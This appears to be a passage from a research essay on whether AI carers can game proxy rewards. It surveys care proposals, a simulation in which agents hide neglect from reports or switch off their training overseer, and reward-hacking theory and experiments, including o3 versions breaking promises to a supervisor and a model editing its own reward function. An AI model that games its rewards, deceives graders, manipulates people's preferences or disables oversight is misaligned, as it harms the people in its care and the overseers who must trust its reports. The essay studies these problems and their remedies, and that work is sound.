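Gopnik's account addresses a weakness in the plan to have machines infer our goals and serve them. People often have conflicting goals and don't know which they really hold. Gopnik wanted to write her column, but kept scrolling through the news until she turned off the internet. A machine that studied her behaviour might have concluded that she wanted more news.

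In Gopnik's terms, an AI carer would promote a person's ability to form and pursue her own goals. Unlike an assistant rewarded for empowerment, it could let her make a choice she couldn't undo, if the choice was her own and she had considered it. But Gopnik proposes no way to measure this ability, and an obvious measure would be easy to game. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 whenever the woman achieves a goal she has chosen. If she has a 30% chance of learning the cello and a 95% chance of finishing a jigsaw, the machine earns more on average by talking her into jigsaws.

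### Christian on accepting, empowering and refusing

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) asks how far the methods of AI research already resemble care. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets incentives like a manager, and such incentives can go wrong in families too. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding him water.

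Later methods came closer to care. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes what someone does, infers the goal behind it and adopts that goal, much as an eighteen-month-old will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. But a machine that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble. Training on human ratings, the method behind ChatGPT, produces the answer that a group of raters would most approve of, which may not suit the person asking.

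Christian concludes from science fiction that a carer must accept people as they are, and must empower them to look after each other and eventually do without its care. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", a machine meets everyone's needs but has strong babies killed because they would be unhappy in the life it provides. The machine changes the population to suit its care, which resembles the flaw Hibbard found in his own design. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt", an automated house does so much for a family that the son is appalled at the idea of tying his own shoes.

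The number of times someone asks for help is an unreliable measure of her independence, because it would also fall if she gave up asking. Christian acknowledges that independence is the wrong aim for someone who is dying. He thinks a carer should still prepare a dying person as far as possible for an experience of her own.

He also accepts that carers sometimes have to refuse, and lists possible justifications:

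- The carer has wishes of its own, such as that a child not be electrocuted.
- The person's future self would be grateful.
- The person's goals conflict, and the carer serves the higher ones.
- Some things are good for people whether they want them or not.

A powerful machine could abuse any of these. Future gratitude is especially easy to manufacture, because a machine that can change a person's mind can make them thankful for whatever it did. Allowing only soft paternalism, which ends once the person knows of the danger, does not help much either. A carer far more intelligent than us would nearly always know of some danger we had missed, so it could hold us back nearly all the time. The rule would protect us only if the carer also had to tell us what it knew and then let us go ahead.

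### Which tricks each proposal rules out

None of the four proposals includes a formula. The table covers whether the home robot would still lock the door, hide the letter or drug the tea if it sincerely pursued each proposal as its goal.

| Proposal | What the robot promotes | Lock the door | Hide the letter | Drug the tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Her happiness and potential, ahead of its own interests | Yes, if it thinks this is best | Yes, if the news would only hurt | Perhaps not, if potential counts for enough |
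| LeCun | The tasks she sets, within limits | Not against her orders | Yes, unless a rule forbids it | Yes, unless a rule forbids it |
| Gopnik | Her ability to form and pursue her own goals | Rarely | No, because she needs the facts to choose | No |
| Christian | Her higher goals and her independence | Sometimes, as a justified refusal | Rarely | No, because it must accept her as she is |

Gopnik and Christian rule out more because they value what the woman does with her own judgement, which deception and drugs both damage. The drawback is that this is harder to observe than a smile.

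The only way left for the robot to game its reward is to turn its camera away when she cries. Whether it does so depends less on its stated goal than on which of Tomasik's two kinds of agent it is. Hinton, LeCun, Gopnik and Christian do not explain how to build the kind that would keep watching.

### A machine child that fetches water

In November 2025, when someone asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun, he replied "Not really". The only known attempt since then is Balogh's preprint of November 2026, which tests a small simulation. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a drive in a language model or a robot.

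Csaba Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Hungary, reasoned that a machine would have to learn care before it could act as a mother. In his simulation, a "child" network shares a world with a few people who get thirsty. The child has two steps to bring water to anyone who asks, and must first replace the water if it is poisoned. Bringing clean water earns 3 points as thanks, but the child can ignore the request and earn points from a task of its own. During training, a "mother" network stops harmful actions and teaches the child to grade each action by what it would do to the other person, and then the mother leaves.

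Balogh shows why a penalty for neglect isn't enough. If the child's own task gives a reward of r and neglect carries a penalty of c, the child prefers neglect whenever r − c is more than 3. With a penalty of 100, that happens when the reward is more than 103. He therefore used a veto, which removes harmful actions from the child's choices whenever a better one exists, no matter how large the reward.

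In the first full test, run five times, no child with the veto poisoned anyone, but one child kept neglecting people it could have helped. Balogh reports that the test overall did not pass the criteria he had set in advance, two of which he now considers badly framed. He then added a safeguard that checks the child's judgements each time it learns something new. Three networks with this safeguard each faced 162 starting situations and caused no avoidable harm. An agent with no veto caused avoidable harm in 144 of them and earned about three times as much from its own task.

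Another experiment tested the camera trick. Balogh gave trained children a new action that hid neglect, so the report of what had happened was always "fine". A child that learned from the reports used it at almost every step, and somebody was waiting about half the time. It caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while its reports showed none. A child that graded the person's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm. It also avoided a version of the action that removed the thirsty person from its view, because Balogh's rules counted a request that vanished unmet as neglect. The comparison somewhat favours that child, because it calculated its grades from a model of the world that Balogh had largely supplied.

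The rest of the simulated world was simple enough for Balogh to list every kind of harm by hand. When he let two people be thirsty at once, or let the water run out, the old grades permitted harmful actions. The simulated people can't refuse a drink or hold a false belief, so the simulation doesn't test whether the child would overrule or deceive them.

It also gives no support to Hinton's claim that an AI mother would keep her instinct. Balogh's guarantees assume that the child cannot tamper with the veto, and he has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it. In a separate experiment, he let the child switch off the mother during training. He calculated that it would leave her on only if the reward it got as thanks for helping was at least 82% of the reward per step for its own task. When the task reward was 6 and the thanks reward was still 3, the children she was training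 by stopping their mistakes often switched her off.

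## The general argument that proxies can be gamed, and the remedies

Balogh could list every harm in his simulated world because he had invented the people in it. The general argument against prosocial rewards starts from the fact that nobody can do this for a real person. A designer cannot measure someone's good directly, so she rewards a proxy such as smiles, calm or thumbs-up ratings. But the agent can affect the person, and so the proxy, in more ways than the designer had in mind. An agent that searches hard enough will therefore find a way to raise the proxy without benefiting the person.

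The cases so far strongly support the claims about proxies and about people. The conclusion is less secure, because it requires both that a harmful way to raise the proxy exists and that training will lead the agent to it. A theorem addresses whether such a way exists.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with the true reward by how each ranks the policies an agent could follow. They call the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the truth. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that

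J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. If no two policies fit this description, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the truth.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the reverse of the owner's ranking.

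Now take a care robot with three ways to spend a day. It earns reward for a resident's measured calm, and the figures are invented:

| What the robot does | Measured calm | True value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Helps her | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sedates her | 1.0 | −5 |

Going from helping to sedating raises her calm and harms her, so this pair is hackable by definition. Even if the robot sedates her only one day in ten and helps on the others, her average calm rises from 0.6 to 0.64 while the true value falls from 1 to 0.4. If it sedates her one day in six, her calm averages about 0.67, and she is no better off than without the robot.

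The pair can still be hackable after the sedatives are locked up. Suppose the robot can instead leave her in front of the television, which scores 0.5 on calm and is worth 0.2 to her. Calm and true value now put the three options in the same order: nothing, television, help. But the robot could also toss a coin each morning to decide between helping and doing nothing, which gives an average calm of 0.3 and an average true value of 0.5. Television beats the coin on calm but loses to it on true value. The two rankings would match for every such mixture only if television scored 0.12 on calm, which is a fifth of help's 0.6, just as television's true value is a fifth of help's.

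Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose an environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose at random. An unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Mixing two policies therefore mixes their scores, so a proxy has to get the distances between options right as well as their order. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot did, there are always unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward.

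### What the theorem leaves open

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The robot with the television, for example, has a hackable proxy, but the policy that produces the most calm is to help every day, which is also best for the resident. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It takes into account even a complicated policy that scores badly on the proxy and does enormous good, though a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change.

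Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Their definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a reference policy, such as what a home's staff do now. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. It is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the robot with the television is safe, but the robot with the sedatives is not if the staff help on some days and do nothing on others. Calm would then track the residents' good perfectly in the home's records, so a manager who checked them would conclude that calm was a good thing to reward.

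Experiments are needed to show whether training finds a harmful policy. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for several simulated environments, and training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The true reward sometimes rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed. Similarly, a care robot might improve for months by helping, and start to do harm only after learning to open the medicine cupboard.

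### Whose judgement counts

The table gives sedation a true value of −5, but that value is open to dispute because the resident's own judgment may depend on when she is asked. She might be outraged by the idea before she is given the drug and content after a year on it. A cleaning robot doesn't have this problem, because dusting the attic doesn't change how clean its owner wants it to be.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what an AI system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her stay healthy by refusing any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. The problem is worse if the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, because it may have learned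 that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her earlier self.

In another example, an AI system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures add up to 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than before it, then over a long enough period every best policy causes the change. Hibbard's machine had the same incentive.

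One could let a different self judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims, and these five show the range:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The system makes her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | The same, and her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | She cannot change her mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her to better ones |
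| Those of everyone she could become | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

They think ordinary training on human ratings is close to the version in which the final self judges, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

A system judged by a person's initial preferences can still change her, even though it gains nothing merely by changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even an unhappy one. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into that life and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it.

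Carroll and colleagues propose the strictest rule, which is in the table's last row. The system may act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. This rules out the drugged tea, because the woman as she is now objects. But selves that only the system could create also get a veto. If a robot could turn her into a recluse, it could not invite her sister to lunch, because the recluse would object.

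The mathematics doesn't determine which self is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers in Bob's example would fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, as it does in good teaching or therapy. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Does a trained agent want its reward?

The argument also seems to assume that an agent trained on a reward will pursue it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential 2022 essay. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would have to prefer getting the reward without any pizza to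 eating pizza unrewarded. Turner limits his claim to a common kind of training that makes rewarded actions more likely without giving the agent a model of its environment to plan with. The writer Gwern has countered that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay.

If Turner is right, a robot that had never given anyone a sedative would not search the medicine cupboard just because it was rewarded for keeping residents calm. But if it once gave a resident a sedative on a doctor's orders and she became calmer, training would make it more likely to give one again, whether or not it wanted a high score. The chatbots in the experiments by Williams and colleagues became more harmful through small steps like this. Turner's objection therefore applies mainly to the claim that an agent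 will think up new ways to raise its reward.

That claim has become more plausible because many recent language models cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the answers that a test expects into the program. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replies that such models find unintended solutions to a task, which is different from pursuing the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

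However, Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could not become an agent's main goal because the agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its goals form. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the beginning. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise by itself.

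*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provides the best test so far. When the grader, the software that scores a model's answers, rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to satisfy its developers. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents that swapped these preferences.

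Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and got a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. A version from late in training broke the promise in 87% of runs if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Over training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

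These versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. Similar tests on programming style showed the same upward trend on average, but its strength varied from test to test. Breaking the promise also got the task done, so the result does not meet Turner's pizza standard. One conversation comes closer. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it does not show how common such answers are.

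In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team stresses that a model can game a reward without seeking it, for example by always skipping difficult tests out of habit. But gaming and seeking rewards are related. On the team's measure of how much a model follows the grader's preferences, a model that another group had trained to game its rewards scored 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

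Models can also game rewards on tasks they were not trained on. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading language models played simple grid games that researchers had designed years earlier to test safety. Without practice, the models earned high visible rewards but did badly on a hidden safety goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which models that had learned harmless forms of cheating then cheated in new settings and sometimes misbehaved in other ways.

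A reader of Turner's later essay took a middle position that fits this evidence well. The reader thought that models like o3 want to "solve the task", but that they take "the task" to be closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model would tamper with a test but probably not with its own reward circuit. None of these experiments rewarded a model for anyone's feelings. But a capable robot that wanted to solve the task of keeping a resident calm, in this sense, might well think of sedatives even if it didn't care about reward.

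### Penalising changes in the person

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict what an agent can do, limit how hard it optimises, or give up optimising rewards. Several researchers have looked for less drastic remedies, such as penalising the agent for changing people.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, addresses systems that choose which posts or videos people see. These systems can earn more clicks by making people's tastes easier to satisfy. The method uses a learned model to predict, before a system is released, how its recommendations would change users' preferences. It then subtracts a penalty from the system's reward based on how far these changes are from ones the designers consider safe. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty caused shifts significantly closer to the safe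 ones. Carroll and his colleagues hoped to apply the method to real users, which would require a reliable model of how preferences lead to choices.

A penalty on the size of a change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that sedation changes the resident by 1 and brings her calm to 1.0, ordinary help changes her by 0.1 and brings it to 0.6, and bereavement counselling changes her by 0.8 and brings it to 0.9. If the robot's reward is her calm minus λ per unit of change, ordinary help beats sedation only when λ is above about 0.44, and counselling beats ordinary help only when λ is below about 0.43. Any penalty large enough to stop the robot sedating her therefore also stops it offering counselling.

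The designers could exempt preference changes that would have happened anyway. But a lonely widow may be gradually coming to prefer never leaving the house, and the penalty would then apply to a robot that coaxed her out but not to one that kept her on that course.

### Removing the incentive to act on her mind

Another approach lets the agent affect a person's beliefs and feelings but ensures that it gains nothing by doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if, like a person's political beliefs, it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They draw a diagram of causes, with arrows from the agent's action to everything it affects and from there to the reward. They then remove the arrows through which the action reaches the delicate part.

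The agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action, such as doing nothing. Suppose a robot is rewarded when a woman takes her heart medicine, and the delicate part is her beliefs. If the robot frightens her with a false story about her heart, she may take the pill. But the calculation uses the beliefs she would have had without the story, so the lie earns nothing. Bringing her the pill and a glass of water still earns reward, because that works without changing her mind.

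This remedy works badly when the reward is for her happiness. If her feelings are the delicate part, the calculation always uses the mood she would have had if the robot had done nothing, so the robot earns no reward for drugging her tea, but also none for making it. A designer would have to reward something else, such as her meals or her medicine, and so would again be choosing proxies for her good.

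Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to change someone's beliefs may still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if accidental influence rarely does harm. They compare beliefs that meet this condition to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but withstands clumsy handling. Most people's political beliefs may be like that, but those of someone who is confused or already suspects a plot may not. The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened to the person's beliefs otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot reveal this, so designers must rely on assumptions about cause and effect.

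### Short horizons and human approval

Some harmful plans bring a reward only later. A robot rewarded for a woman's smiles might discourage her friends from visiting because, months afterwards, she will smile more at the robot. Ordinary training can credit the later reward to the earlier step and so teach the whole plan.

*MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a way to prevent this. The agent learns to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's score for how useful each action seems for the future. Turning a friend away brings no immediate smile, and an overseer who saw it would disapprove, so training would not reinforce it. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways a person can follow and approve of.

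The method guards against gaming that takes several steps but still allows gaming in a single step, which its designers consider easier to deal with. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, it could have helped with advice on risky acts, where the high ratings came later. It would do little in booking conversations, where the high ratings came immediately and an overseer who relied on the chatbot's account would also approve.

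Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon can create bad incentives as well as remove them. An exaggerated headline wins a click today but loses trust later, and only a system that looks ahead would account for that loss. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. In *MONA*, the overseer has to forecast the long-term effects that the short horizon leaves out. The method's safety therefore depends on how well the overseer can foresee the effects of an agent's actions, and she may lose that ability as agents become more capable.

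### Leaving the machine unsure of what she wants

Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, has long proposed building machines that are uncertain about people's goals. In an assistance game, the mathematical version of this idea, a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine treats what she says and does as evidence about the reward, so it should have a reason to ask her and to let her stop it.

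Suppose a robot considers rearranging a woman's kitchen while she is out. It thinks there is a 60% chance she would like this, which is worth 4, and a 40% chance she would hate it, which is worth −5. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because if she says no, the robot leaves the kitchen alone, which is worth 0. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues used similar reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to show when a machine would let a person switch it off.

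The benefit of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% confident, going ahead is worth 3.91 and asking is worth 3.96. If it counts the inconvenience of a question as 0.1, it will rearrange the kitchen without asking. That does no harm if its confidence is justified, but a robot with a bad model of people can be very confident and wrong. Its evidence is also ambiguous, as Gopnik's scrolling through the news was. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that even a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate an irrational person's wants from her mistakes.

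If the shared reward is fixed by what the person wants now, the robot has no reason to drug her tea, just as in Hibbard's 2012 design. Both designs still face the problem that wants change, and Carroll and colleagues found no neat answer to it. Serving one person's wants faithfully can also harm others, as it did the bystander in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

### Rules against deception

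A designer could also forbid certain acts. Like Balogh's veto, such a rule removes an act from the agent's choices, however much reward the act would earn. A rule against unprescribed drugs would leave the care robot with helping, television and doing nothing. The proxy would still be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but the worst remaining policy would be useless rather than harmful.

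The designer has to think of each rule beforehand. A rule against deception would not stop the robot from drugging the tea openly or locking the front door. Someone or something must also detect when a rule is broken. The judge in the experiments by Williams and colleagues caught invented bookings but missed the chatbot's subtler way of hiding the failure.

If developers teach a rule by rewarding obedience, an agent may learn to obey only when it expects a grader to reward it. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and in 13% when it believed otherwise. A developer who had tested it only under the first belief would have thought it fairly trustworthy. A check outside the model that blocks forbidden actions before they happen does not depend on the model's beliefs, but it must be able to recognise those actions, and a forbidden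 dose of medicine is much easier to recognise than a misleading sentence.

Even a perfectly enforced rule against deception has to define deception. If it forbids only false statements, a robot can avoid telling a widow with dementia yet again that her husband is dead by asking her about him instead, but it can also leave the hospital's letter in the drawer. If the rule also forbids silence about anything that matters to her, the robot must hand over the letter, but it must also tell the widow that her husband is dead every time she asks where he is.
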